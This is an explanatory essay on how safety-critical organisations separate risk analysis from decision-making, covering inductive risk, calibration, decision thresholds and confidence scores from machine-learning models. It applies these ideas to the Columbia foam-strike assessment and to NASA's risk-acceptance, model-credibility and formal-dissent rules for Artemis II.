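# Human Decisions on Machine Predictions in Safety-Critical Systems

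## Who analyses, who decides, and what confidence means

In space flight, nuclear power, weather warning and medicine, organisations usually split a dangerous decision between two parties. An analyst, who may be a person, a team or a machine, estimates what will happen and how uncertain that estimate is. A decision maker has the authority to act on the estimate and accepts the remaining risk. For a long time the analyst was a person using instruments and, later, computer simulations. Machine-learning systems, which are programs that derive rules from past examples, now do part of this work. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), these systems have become common in medical imaging and diagnosis, where they advise a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient.

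Suppose that after days of rain, an engineer calculates a 4% chance that a reservoir will overtop its dam before morning, and an official in the town below must decide whether to order an evacuation. The engineer understands the spillway and the rainfall record. The official knows how many hospital patients would have to move and how a false alarm would affect people's response to the next warning, and will answer to the town for either decision. Without the 4% estimate the official would be guessing, but the estimate alone doesn't determine whether to evacuate.

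### Why institutions separate the roles

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (National Research Council, 1983) is the standard statement of how analysing a risk differs from deciding what to do about it. Congress had asked for the study after years of bitter argument over how federal agencies regulated saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other suspected health hazards. The committee defined risk assessment as using the factual evidence to work out the health effects of exposure to a hazard, and risk management as weighing the policy options and choosing one in light of engineering data and social, economic and political concerns. It wanted agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two so that a reader could tell which parts of a regulation rested on the assessment and which on a policy choice.

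The committee rejected some critics' proposal to move the analysts into a separate organisation. It argued that analysts and managers need to talk in both directions, and that moving staff would add nothing to what is known about a chemical. It asked instead for written assessments that include the reasons for the choice of methods, independent scientific review, and uniform guidelines for drawing inferences from limited data. In the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), D. Warner North, a committee member, recalled a further condition, that agencies should publish the assessment before they make the decision.

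The committee also conceded that the assessment itself includes policy choices. Someone has to choose a mathematical model to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, and the data often do not show which model is right. The 1983 line therefore separates the judgments that go into an estimate from those that go into a decision about what to do, and does not neatly divide facts from values.

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which looks after more than 600 dams, divides these roles in much the same way. Yoe's manual for the Corps, *Principles of Risk Analysis for Water Resources* (2017), always leaves the risk manager to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and calls the answer "a matter of subjective judgment, not a scientific determination". In the foreword, David Moser, the Corps' chief economist, requires analysts to disclose the sources and validity of their data, models and assumptions,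 to give ranges with likelihoods where they can, and to state their overall confidence in the figures that reach the decision maker. The manual came out of the Corps' response to Hurricane Katrina, after two reviews found that the Corps needed to treat uncertainty more explicitly. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for heads of public agencies, has experts supply the likelihood and impact of each risk, while leaders examine how much risk they can tolerate and at what point they would act. NASA builds a similar split into its procedure for accepting risk.

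### Can the analyst stay out of the decision?

Philosophers have debated since the 1950s whether this division is possible even in principle. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it is not. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist must therefore judge whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is sound. A sensible person demands far more evidence for the first, for ethical reasons. Philosophers now use the term inductive risk for the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, including the consequences of the error.

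An engineer who reports "the dam will hold" has decided for the town that a 4% chance of failure is small enough to ignore. This is the kind of judgment Rudner described.

The obvious remedy is to report the 4%. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) made the general reply that scientists should assign probabilities and leave acceptance to others. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus, with a physician deciding whether to inoculate a child and a veterinarian deciding whether to inoculate a monkey. No single verdict on the batch suits both decisions, because a standard strict enough for the child is too strict for the monkey. But the physician and the veterinarian can use the same probability, each combining it with the stakes of their own case.

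Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p, and acceptance was the point in dispute. Jeffrey answered that scientists do not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This answer is weak. Jeffrey himself listed Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

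Later work has mostly favoured Rudner's conclusion. The engineer who writes 4% has already chosen a rainfall record and a runoff model and decided when to stop checking, and a mistake in any of these choices could hurt someone. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise policy makers cannot avoid such judgments, for fundamental practical reasons. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the ideal of a value-free science appears to have lost support among philosophers since 2000. Jeffrey's advice is still a good rule for how to report results, because a reported 4% leaves the official far more room to decide than a reported "safe", even if values helped to produce the 4%.

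The dispute also applies to machine learning, but there the developer may have made the decision years before the user meets the case. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) separates a risk predictor, which outputs a probability, from a classifier, which outputs yes or no by comparing that probability with a fixed threshold. A developer who supplies only the yes or no has accepted or rejected a hypothesis for every future user. Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian would receive the same "positive" and could not undo that decision. Rudner's argument applies in full to this developer's choice. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* cites an example from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in which a program that recognises human shapes can be allowed more mistakes if it switches on an office light than if it steers a car.

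If the product passes on the probability, users can set their own thresholds, which restores most of Jeffrey's division but not all of it, because the developer's values can also enter during training. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, points out that modellers choose how heavily to weigh the different errors a classifier can make, and that the data do not determine those weights. Suppose a developer considers a missed cancer ten times as bad as a false alarm and has the training procedure penalise it accordingly. If a fraction p of similar patients have cancer and misses are weighted w times as heavily as false alarms, the output that minimises the usual training penalty is wp/(wp + 1 − p). With p = 4% and w = 10, the output is about 29%. A doctor who reads the 29% as the chance of cancer unknowingly adopts the developer's weighting of errors.

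Sterkenburg warns against concluding that values explain every design choice, since many choices are made to get the answer right. But he too finds value judgments unavoidable in practice.

### Calibration and discrimination

If an analyst is to report probabilities, the decision maker needs to know whether they mean anything. The basic test is calibration. An analyst is calibrated if, for every probability p that the analyst states,

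P(event | stated probability p) = p.

It should flood on about 20% of the nights given a 20% chance of flooding. Testing this requires many forecasts, because a single flood after a 20% forecast neither confirms nor refutes that forecast.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 30 of 1,000 storms flood a valley, a forecaster who states 3% before every storm is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which storms are more dangerous. A second forecaster states 21% before 100 of the storms, 21 of which bring floods, and 1% before the other 900, 9 of which do. He is also calibrated, but his forecasts separate dangerous storms from mild ones, an ability called discrimination.

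A forecaster can also discriminate without calibration. If the second forecaster divided all his numbers by twenty, he would state 1.05% and 0.05%. He would still rank the storms as before, but every number would be far too low. The change would not affect a measure based only on ranking, but it would affect a decision maker who compares the number with a threshold.

### The probability at which to act

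The cost of a protective action, C, and the loss it would prevent, L, determine the threshold. Both are measured on the same scale, and we assume for now that the action protects fully.

| | Dam overtops | Dam holds |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | C | C |
| Stay | L | 0 |

If the probability of overtopping is p, evacuation costs C whatever happens, and staying costs pL on average. Jeffrey's rule for rational choice is to weight each outcome by its probability, add up, and take the action with the better total. Evacuation is better when pL is greater than C, that is, when

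p > C/L.

With C = 1 and L = 50, the decision threshold is 2%. The engineer's estimate of 4% is above it, so the official should evacuate. An official in the next town has a large hospital to empty, so C is 3 and the threshold is 6%. That official should not evacuate, even if both officials accept the engineer's estimate.

Applying the rule to the 1,000 storms shows the value of discrimination. An official who uses the first forecaster sees 3% every time, so he or she always acts and pays 1,000. An official who uses the second forecaster acts on 100 storms, which costs 100, and loses 50 on each of the 9 floods that follow a forecast of 1%, for a total of 550. If the second forecaster's numbers are divided by twenty, none reaches 2%, so the official never acts and the 30 floods cost 1,500.

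If a model replaces the engineer and outputs 1% on nights when the true rate is 4%, the official compares 1% with the 2% threshold and tells people to stay. Over 100 such nights, the official expects one disaster and a loss of 50, half the loss from evacuating every night. On average there are actually four disasters and a loss of 200, twice the loss from evacuating every night. An error of three percentage points has led to the wrong decision. If the model had output 10%, a larger error, the official would still have correctly evacuated. How much a calibration error matters depends on the threshold, so a developer who does not know the users' thresholds cannot say how much error is tolerable.

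The rule also shows why the two numbers should come from different people. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) lists common ways of confusing them, including wishful thinking, in which people conclude that an event is probable because it would bring high gains. An engineer who raises the probability of a flood from 1% to 3% because the flood would be terrible counts its severity twice, once in p and once in L.

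### Chance, ignorance, and confidence in a probability

Uncertainty about the dam has two sources, which Yoe describes as facts we do not know and a universe that is inherently variable. Technical writers call the first epistemic and the second aleatory. More information reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Nobody has checked whether a spillway gate has jammed, but someone can walk out and look. Tonight's rain varies by chance, and beyond some point more study will not make it easier to predict.

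A probability alone does not show how much evidence supports it. Suppose two engineers both estimate a 4% chance of overtopping. One bases the estimate on 625 comparable nights, 25 of which ended in overtopping, and the other on 25 nights, one of which did. A standard 95% interval runs from roughly 2.5% to 6% for the first estimate and from about 0.1% to 20% for the second, so the first engineer has much better grounds for confidence.

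This should change the decision only if the official can wait. If the official must decide now and 4% is the best estimate, the rule p > C/L gives the same answer for both engineers. If there are six hours to spare, an official advised by the second engineer has good reason to send someone to check the gate, because the result could easily push the estimate below 2%. Every value in the first engineer's interval is already high enough to justify evacuation.

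Sometimes an analyst won't commit to a single probability, and many statisticians of Jeffrey's day held that none could be justified in such cases. If the engineer gives only a range, from 1% to 4%, staying has an expected loss between 0.5 and 2 and evacuating has a loss of 1, so the rule doesn't settle the choice. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed the minimax criterion, which picks the action whose worst case is least bad, and here it favours evacuation. Jeffrey thought minimax far too pessimistic as a general policy. He accepted that following it is sometimes wise but admitted that he couldn't say when. A dam above a town seems a plausible case, though residents who were evacuated on every wet night would soon ignore the warnings.

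### Where a model's confidence number comes from

A typical classifier computes a score for each possible label, then converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. People read these numbers as the model's confidence. Their meaning comes from training. For each example, the training procedure computes a penalty of −log q, known as cross-entropy, where q is the number the model gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 when q is 0.9 and about 4.6 when q is 0.01. The procedure then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

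If a fraction p of the cases that look alike to the model are positive, the average penalty for an output q is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). This is smallest when q = p, so the best output is the true frequency. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) therefore states that a well-specified model estimates probabilities and doesn't only pick the most likely label. In practice, "well-specified" is a strong condition, because the model must be able to represent the true pattern and have enough data to find it.

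Nothing in the procedure makes q reflect a lack of knowledge. Consider a model with one input, a brightness reading x from a scan, whose output is 1/(1 + e^(5 − x)), and suppose every training scan had a reading between 0 and 10. A reading of 7 gives 88%. A reading of 40, which a faulty scanner might produce, gives almost exactly 100%, because the formula extends the same straight-line relationship between brightness and log-odds beyond the training data. An output of 50% is also ambiguous, since it may come from thousands of similar cases that split evenly or from a range with no training cases.

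Engineers can estimate a model's lack of knowledge separately, for example by training several models and measuring how far they disagree on a new input. But this takes extra work, and the estimate does not always inform the decision. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews digital twins, which are computer models that update themselves from sensors on a physical system and feed decisions back to it. The review found that researchers have largely studied prediction, uncertainty and decision-making as separate capabilities.

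A probability can be accurate and still not be the one the decision depends on. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* deals with medical software that first classifies a patient's condition and then looks up the risk of a bad outcome. Suppose the classifier gives a 60% probability to a mild condition with a 1% risk and 40% to a serious one with a 20% risk. If the outcome depends only on the condition, the patient's risk is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%. Software that keeps only the most likely condition displays 1%. A doctor who acts only when the risk is above 2% would then wrongly decide not to act, even if the classifier had passed every test of accuracy.

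### What to ask a human expert

An official who gets an estimate of 4% from an engineer can ask which rainfall record it is based on, what it assumes about the gates, and what would have to be true for the figure to be 10%. From the answers, the official can tell that the engineer has not heard about this afternoon's repair. The 1983 committee's written assessments serve the same purpose by explaining the choice of methods.

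A track record on rare disasters is hard to build. It takes hundreds of outcomes to tell a calibrated 1% forecast from a calibrated 4% forecast, and few engineers have seen even one dam overtop. The official therefore relies mostly on the engineer's record with smaller, more common events. A model that has run on thousands of logged cases may well have a more informative track record.

Experts can also say where their competence ends. A good engineer who knows concrete dams but not earth ones will say so and name a colleague to call. The one-input model above cannot flag unfamiliar inputs unless its developer builds a separate check for them. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that a model needs more outside validation and transparency when the consequences of error are worse.

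Finally, the official can ask the engineer to sign the estimate. The signature puts the engineer's professional reputation behind it, and an inquiry can later call the engineer to explain it. In medicine, the practitioner who takes a model's advice carries this responsibility. The National Academies committee observes that this arrangement fits badly with much of safety engineering, which expects developers to show before deployment that a system is safe without a person there to catch its errors.

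## Space Shuttle Columbia, 2003: a model used outside its tested range

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off with seven astronauts on 16 January 2003. After 81.7 seconds, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Columbia completed its sixteen-day mission. When it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air entered through a hole in the front edge of the wing and melted the aluminium structure inside. The shuttle broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and the whole crew died.

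NASA had known about the strike since the day after launch. Engineers had run a model that predicted serious damage, but they argued that the real damage would be smaller and reported no threat to the landing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs the physical failure and the decisions made during the flight.

The analysts were the Debris Assessment Team, engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations. Rodney Rocha of NASA and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance led the team. Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which had authority over the flight. The analysts' results reached her through the Mission Evaluation Room, an engineering support office under Don McCormack. NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team" with defined duties whenever something happened outside past experience.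 The Debris Assessment Team never received that status, so no manager directed its work, and its only instruction was to report by 24 January.

### How Crater turned foam into a depth

Heat-resistant tiles covered the underside of the wing, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a tough but brittle composite, formed its leading edge. From the launch film, Boeing analysts estimated that the foam measured up to 20 by 16 by 6 inches and had hit at about 750 feet per second, at an angle of less than 20 degrees. The Board later called these estimates remarkably accurate. To get from them to a depth of damage in the tile, the analysts used Crater, an equation that engineers had devised in 1966 for micrometeoroid pits and adapted to shuttle tile between 1979 and 1985:

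p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of penetration, L and d are the projectile's length and diameter, and ρ_P is its density. V is the part of the projectile's speed directed into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's compressive strength and density. The number 0.0195 comes from experiments.

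Engineers had checked the Crater equation against ice and foam tests in 1978, 1979 and 1999. No test projectile was larger than three cubic inches, because nobody believed anything bigger could hit the shuttle. Within the tested range, Crater predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made, so engineers called it conservative. They normally used it on launch day to judge whether ice falling from the tank was a danger. For Columbia, they applied it to a piece of foam they estimated at up to 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the test maximum. The Board's best estimate of its size was 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the maximum.

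The equation still returns a number for such a piece. Take a test block 3 inches long and 1 inch thick, and replace it with a cylinder 20 inches long and 6 inches across, the dimensions that the analysts used. If density, speed and tile stay the same, the predicted depth grows by a factor of

[(20/6)^0.45 × 6] / [(3/1)^0.45 × 1] ≈ 6.3.

Nearly all of that increase comes from the single d in the middle of the formula, which makes depth proportional to the projectile's width. Engineers had validated the formula only for widths up to 2 inches, so nobody knew whether the proportion held at 6 inches. V* had the same problem. The team noted on one slide that it varies with the projectile's size, but the only value on the slide, 200 feet per second, was for a projectile of three cubic inches.

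The foam was further outside the tested range than a check of each input would suggest. Its density, speed and ratio of length to width were all within the validated limits, and its width exceeded them only by a factor of three. But a piece with 400 times the volume has 400 times the energy at the same density and speed. It can also hit several tiles at once, whereas every test had aimed at a single tile. The Board concluded that Crater's precision is unknown outside the validated limits. The same problem arises when a weather model is used to forecast a storm unlike any on record.

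An experienced user might have raised this. Boeing had certified the engineer who ran Crater that weekend, but he had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this foam. Until then, specialists at Boeing's office in Huntington Beach, California, had performed or overseen the Crater analyses. Boeing had just finished moving the work to Houston, and nobody there asked the specialists for help. The Board found that in October 2002 the Shuttle Program had predicted that the move would increase the risk to missions through the end of 2003.

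### Two alarms, and how the engineers discounted them

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium skin to the heat of re-entry. The team set the result aside because Crater had overpredicted damage in the small-debris tests and because the equation does not account for the tile's "densified" lower layer, which is much stronger than the fragile material above it.

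The point about the lower layer was reasonable, because a formula that leaves out the strongest part of the tile should overestimate the damage. But nobody could work out from this how much shallower the real hole would be, and no test had shown the layer stopping a block of that size. The argument from past overprediction was much weaker. The formula had overpredicted the damage from three-cubic-inch pieces, but that error might shrink or reverse for a piece 400 times larger, so the old tests didn't show that the formula would be conservative for the larger piece.

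Still, the team was probably right about the tile. Investigators later fired foam at a tile-covered landing-gear door and saw insignificant damage at angles below 20 degrees. In flight, foam would have hit that door at roughly five degrees.

The fatal mistake concerned the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. The team used a similar formula for these panels, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with ice cylinders 0.875 inches wide and 3.75 inches long. The engineers had built it to help designers choose a panel thickness, not to predict damage in flight. According to the formula, a strike at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. A separate "transport" analysis of the foam's path gave 15 possible strike regions and angles. Twelve were on tile, and one put the foam on the leading edge at 21 degrees. Taken at face value, the two analyses together predicted a hole in the wing in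 that scenario.

The team reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and concluded that foam would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. Foam is less dense, but this piece was also much heavier than the test ice. The investigators estimated its weight at 1.67 pounds, more than twenty times the weight of an ice cylinder of the test size (about 0.07 pounds). Going from 15 to 21 degrees also raises the part of the speed directed into the panel by about 38%. The lower density had to outweigh both effects, and nobody calculated or tested whether it did. The new limit was exactly the angle of the one scenario that the team needed to rule out. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* calls this step a "qualitative extrapolation" and records that some engineers were uncomfortable with it. The team did no other analysis of damage to the panels.

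After the accident, investigators used a gas gun to fire a 1.67-pound foam block at a panel that had flown on the shuttle Atlantis. The block hit at 777 feet per second and 25.1 degrees and made a hole of about 16 by 17 inches. The test showed that foam could breach the leading edge in a strike like Columbia's, which shuttle managers had believed impossible. It can't determine what a strike at exactly 21 degrees would have done, because the test angle was steeper.

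Both formulas gave alarming answers and people discounted both, so the failure was not automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. If the foam was too far outside the tests for Crater's prediction to count, people had no sound basis for correcting it by judgment either. The right conclusion was that nobody knew how bad the damage was. Rocha came close to writing this on 21 January, when he warned that without better pictures the answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible".

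### What each level heard

The team briefed McCormack at 7 a.m. on 24 January. So many engineers came that some stood along the hallway. The team presented five damage scenarios, mostly about tile, in about 40 minutes. They stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside the range of its test data. They concluded that their analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue, NASA's term for a threat to the vehicle and crew.

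That wording could mean either that there was no danger or that the analysis was too weak to find one. Engineers who were present told the Board that they believed management had taken it the first way and paid little attention to the uncertainties.

The slides encouraged this. One was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A manager could easily take "conservatism" to mean that the wing had margin to spare, but it described the choice of test models. The comparison of 1,920 cubic inches with 3 was on the last line, below six levels of headings and bullets. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the presentation of information whose critique the Board reprinted, suggested that a better title would have mentioned the "irrelevance" of the models. He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" on the slide, with meanings ranging from a detectable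 effect in a calibration test to damage that would kill everyone aboard.

An hour later McCormack summarised the briefing to Ham's team from memory or notes, without the charts, in about three minutes.

| Stage | Conclusion | Doubts passed on with it |
|---|---|---|
| Crater run, 18–19 January | Damage deeper than the tile | The engineer's own reservations |
| Briefing to McCormack, 24 January, 7 a.m. | Analysis does not show a safety-of-flight issue | Point of impact unknown; foam up to 640 times larger than the test pieces; one case unfinished |
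| McCormack to the Mission Management Team, 8 a.m. | No burn-through; possible tile repairs after landing | Size, place and angle of the strike uncertain; one case unfinished |
| Evaluation room log, 8:59 a.m. | Apparently no safety-of-flight issue | None |
| Official minutes of the 8 a.m. meeting | Strike not mentioned | None |

McCormack did tell the managers that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the inputs, but the doubt about the model itself was lost between 7 and 8 a.m. He introduced Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool" and did not mention that they were using it on a piece hundreds of times too large. His only comment on the leading edge was a vague sentence to the effect that a hit there raised no issue. Nobody mentioned the extrapolation from 15 to 21 degrees.

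Ham then asked for a simpler version. When McCormack described losing an entire tile, she asked, "It would be a turnaround issue only?", meaning repair work before the next flight, and he answered, "Right." Nobody asked a technical question or requested a written paper. Ham heard only the conclusion, without a range of uncertainty. The Board thought that engineers should have quantified that range, using tools NASA already had, and that managers should have demanded it.

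About eight hours before the engineers' briefing, a flight director had emailed Columbia's commander and pilot that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". He mentioned the strike only in case a reporter asked about it.

### Three requests for a photograph

NASA could have obtained better evidence from the US military, which had classified means of photographing a spacecraft in orbit and an agreement that let NASA use them. Managers received three separate requests for such images. Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed launch film, asked on 17 January, the day his group found the strike. Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager, asked on 21 January on behalf of his employees on the assessment team. The whole team agreed that same day to request images, and Rocha emailed the request to his superiors in the engineering directorate.

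Rocha's request took the wrong route, because requests during a mission normally went through the evaluation room to Ham's team. Managers later described it as an engineering wish, not an operational need. The earlier requests did reach officials who contacted the Defense Department, and the military began looking for suitable cameras on the morning of 22 January, but NASA cancelled the requests within 90 minutes.

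Ham had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and all of them had said no. She never asked the team analysing the strike, and she has said publicly that she did not know its members wanted images. Her other reasons, according to NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission*, a teaching case based on the Board's work, were that turning the shuttle towards the cameras would interrupt the science experiments and that earlier orbital pictures had been poor. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the clearance to know what the military's cameras could do, and nobody tried to find out.

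Under the rule p > C/L, giving up a few hours of experiments is worthwhile even at a tiny probability of losing the crew, provided that doing so can help prevent the loss. A photograph cannot prevent the loss by itself, so Ham's objection at the time, that NASA could do nothing about any damage it found, needs an answer.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Findings* that if managers had established before the seventh day of the flight that the damage was potentially catastrophic, NASA might have had time to prepare the shuttle Atlantis and reach Columbia before its supplies ran out. A repair in orbit was also possible, though NASA rated it high risk. Neither option was certain to save the crew, but before anyone had worked out what the options were, managers had decided that nothing could be done. Ham's cancellation came on the seventh day. On the Board's timetable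 the chance of a rescue had probably gone by then, so the delay in acting on Page's request of 17 January was the more serious failure.

### Who had to prove what

After the cancellation, a United Space Alliance manager told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only if the team had a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what this meant, most shrugged. The team could not show that the damage was bad enough to make pictures mandatory, because it needed them to find out how bad the damage was.

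The Board's main criticism was that NASA had reversed the burden of proof. Managers of a dangerous operation should require evidence that it is safe to continue, but NASA required engineers to produce evidence that it was unsafe. Rudner's argument supports this criticism, because he held that the evidence we demand should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Managers accepted the hypothesis that the shuttle was safe on the basis of judgment and a few slides, even though seven people would die if it was wrong.

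Past flights made it easier to believe that foam was a small hazard. In 2002 foam from the same part of the tank had dented equipment on a booster rocket, and the review before the next launch classified foam loss as an "accepted risk". During Columbia's flight, Ham reread the justification for that launch and called it "lousy". The Board inferred that she was thinking mainly of the next mission, which a flawed justification could delay. Accepting a risk means deciding to proceed despite a hazard, but managers were now treating that decision as evidence that the hazard was small.

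The statistical evidence was also weak. The investigation eventually counted six earlier flights that had lost foam from this spot, and all six landed safely. If each loss had the same probability q of destroying the shuttle, the chance of six safe landings would be (1 − q)^6. That stays above 5% for any q up to about 39%, so six safe landings were consistent with either a negligible risk or a very large one.

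Much of the managers' technical advice came informally from Calvin Schomburg, an engineer whom they regarded as the expert on the heat shield. He told them from the start that any damage would be a maintenance matter. Schomburg was an expert on the tiles but not on the carbon panels, and neither he nor the managers distinguished between the two. When Ham asked by email whether foam was too light to endanger the shuttle, another manager, Lambert Austin, replied "NO" and named the leading-edge panels among the critical areas. Austin was right, but at a meeting two days later the managers accepted the opposite conclusion.

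The engineers' dissent weakened as it passed up to management. On 22 January Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal to obtain photographs "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Other engineers told investigators that they feared ridicule. Four days later, after Boeing's analysts assured him that they were confident in their work, Rocha reported that the last unfinished case showed no safety-of-flight issue. On 27 January a manager called Rocha and several other engineers together and asked whether they agreed with that conclusion. The answer was unanimous because the manager had asked about the conclusion and not about the evidence for it. Most of the structural engineers at the Johnson Space Center, where they worked, still wanted the photographs.

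Safety staff were supposed to be an independent check. They attended the meetings of all three groups but, the Board found, stayed largely silent. When NASA's most senior safety official heard about the possible request for imagery, he deferred to the shuttle managers. The safety offices depended on the Shuttle Program for most of their funding, and the same program controlled schedule, cost, safety and waivers of technical requirements.

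The Board named the people who made each decision but warned that replacing them would not solve the problem. It recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical standards, and it would verify launch readiness for itself. The Board also asked NASA to replace tools like Crater with validated physics-based models and to set in advance the level of damage that would trigger an inspection or repair in orbit. NASA's later rules on models and on formal dissent, which it applied to Artemis II, address many of the same problems.

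## Artemis II, 2022 to 2026: NASA's process for accepting risk

In December 2022 Artemis I, the first of NASA's new lunar missions, ended when an uncrewed Orion capsule returned from the Moon and landed safely in the Pacific, but chunks of its heat shield were missing. Artemis II would carry four astronauts behind a nearly identical shield, which technicians had attached to the capsule before Artemis I flew. NASA decided to keep that shield and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. Several former NASA specialists thought the capsule should not carry a crew. The astronauts returned safely on 10 April 2026.

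As with Columbia, engineers had to use a simplified model to judge whether a heat shield would protect a crew. This time they had three years instead of a week. They also had rules, many of which NASA wrote after Columbia, on how to report an analysis and who may accept a risk.

### From alternatives to an accepted risk

NASA calls its method risk-informed decision making. The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three parts of two steps each. Planners first set objectives with measures of success, then list the alternatives. Analysts assess the risk of each alternative and write up the results as a "technical basis for deliberation". A forum then discusses the alternatives, drops the weaker ones and presents the rest to the decision maker, who selects one, accepts its risk and records the reasons. NASA's original 2010 handbook on the method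 had the same three parts, but its last step, to deliberate, select an alternative and document the rationale, did not name acceptance of the risk.

The analysts provide a probability distribution for each measure, such as cost, launch date or the chance of losing the crew. They also provide sensitivity studies, which show how much the results change when an assumption changes, and a judgment of how credible the analysis is. They do not decide how much risk to tolerate.

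Suppose engineers compare two paths home by the thickness of heat shield left at landing. For path A they predict 20 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 6 mm. For path B they predict 16 mm, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. If both distributions are normal, they can work out for each path the thickness t that satisfies

P(thickness left < t) = tolerated risk.

| Tolerated risk | t for path A | t for path B |
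|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.0 mm | 16.0 mm |
| 20% | 15.0 mm | 14.3 mm |
| 0.1% | 1.5 mm | 9.8 mm |

The handbook's term for such values is risk-normalised performance targets. A manager who accepts a one-in-five chance of falling short should choose A, and a manager with a crew aboard, who accepts only one in a thousand, should choose B. The engineers' distributions are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on how much risk the manager will tolerate. The last row is the least reliable because it depends on the far tail of a curve that engineers have usually fitted to a few tests. Dezfuli and colleagues therefore treat "unknown or underappreciated" risks separately and have planners estimate how much extra margin to leave for them.

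They also rule out "minimise risk" as an objective. An agency could achieve that by never launching anything.

The heat shield for Orion's first test flight, in 2014, was made of this same material, Avcoat, and cracked during manufacturing. *Estimating Orion Heat Shield Failure Due To Ablator Cracking* (Vander Kam and Gage, 2016) describes how engineers combined the probability of a crack during the flight with the probability that the structure underneath would then overheat. On this basis, the Orion Program accepted a 1-in-160,000 risk of losing the vehicle. Ruling out a higher risk at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 480,000 flights without such a loss, so the estimate can be no more reliable than the model used to calculate it.

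### What NASA requires of a model

After the Columbia accident, investigators asked NASA to improve how it develops, documents and operates models, and NASA traces its handbook on modelling to that request. The rules are in NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024), which replaced a 2016 version. A program defines the criteria a model must meet, and a technical authority, an official outside the program's management, approves them.

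The first edition, in 2008, rated eight factors from 0 to 4. Two concerned the model. Verification was whether the software solves its equations correctly, and validation was whether its results match reality. Three concerned a particular use of the model: the quality of the inputs, the uncertainty of the results, and their robustness to changes in the assumptions. The rest were the model's history of use, the way its owners managed it, and the qualifications of the people running it. According to ESRD, a simulation software company, the current edition groups the ratings into one assessment of the model's capability and another of the results. Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?* explains that the top validation score requires every output to compare well with data from the real system across its full operation. Crater, the equation that engineers used to analyze Columbia's foam strike, would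 have scored badly on validation for a piece of foam that size.

Analysts must give the decision maker an estimate of the uncertainty along with the result, or state that nobody made one. They must also warn explicitly if the model missed its acceptance criteria or if someone ran it outside its limits. NASA notes that a group of the standard's earlier requirements demanded only documentation, so an analyst who had done nothing to address one of them could comply by writing that down. This is a low bar for the analysis, but the managers of Columbia's flight did not receive even this documentation.

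A highly rated model can still be wrong. In a presentation on the first edition, NASA (2010) stressed that the scale rates the rigour of the process and is not meant to measure credibility itself. Half of NASA's ten centres opposed adopting the standard in 2008. NASA (2025) has since revised the accompanying handbook and added guidance on applying the standard to artificial intelligence models.

### Technical authority and formal dissent

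In response to the Columbia board's call for an independent technical authority, NASA separated two lines of authority. Program managers are responsible for cost, schedule and results. Technical authorities for engineering, safety and health are responsible for technical standards and are not funded by the program. A program manager can accept a remaining risk to human life only if the technical authorities agree that it is acceptable and the people who will bear it, or their representative, consent.

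A team member who disagrees with a decision on substantive grounds can ask for a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the document to the next level of management. They can appeal as far as the Administrator, the head of NASA. The concern in Rodney Rocha's unsent email about Columbia would have been well suited to this procedure.

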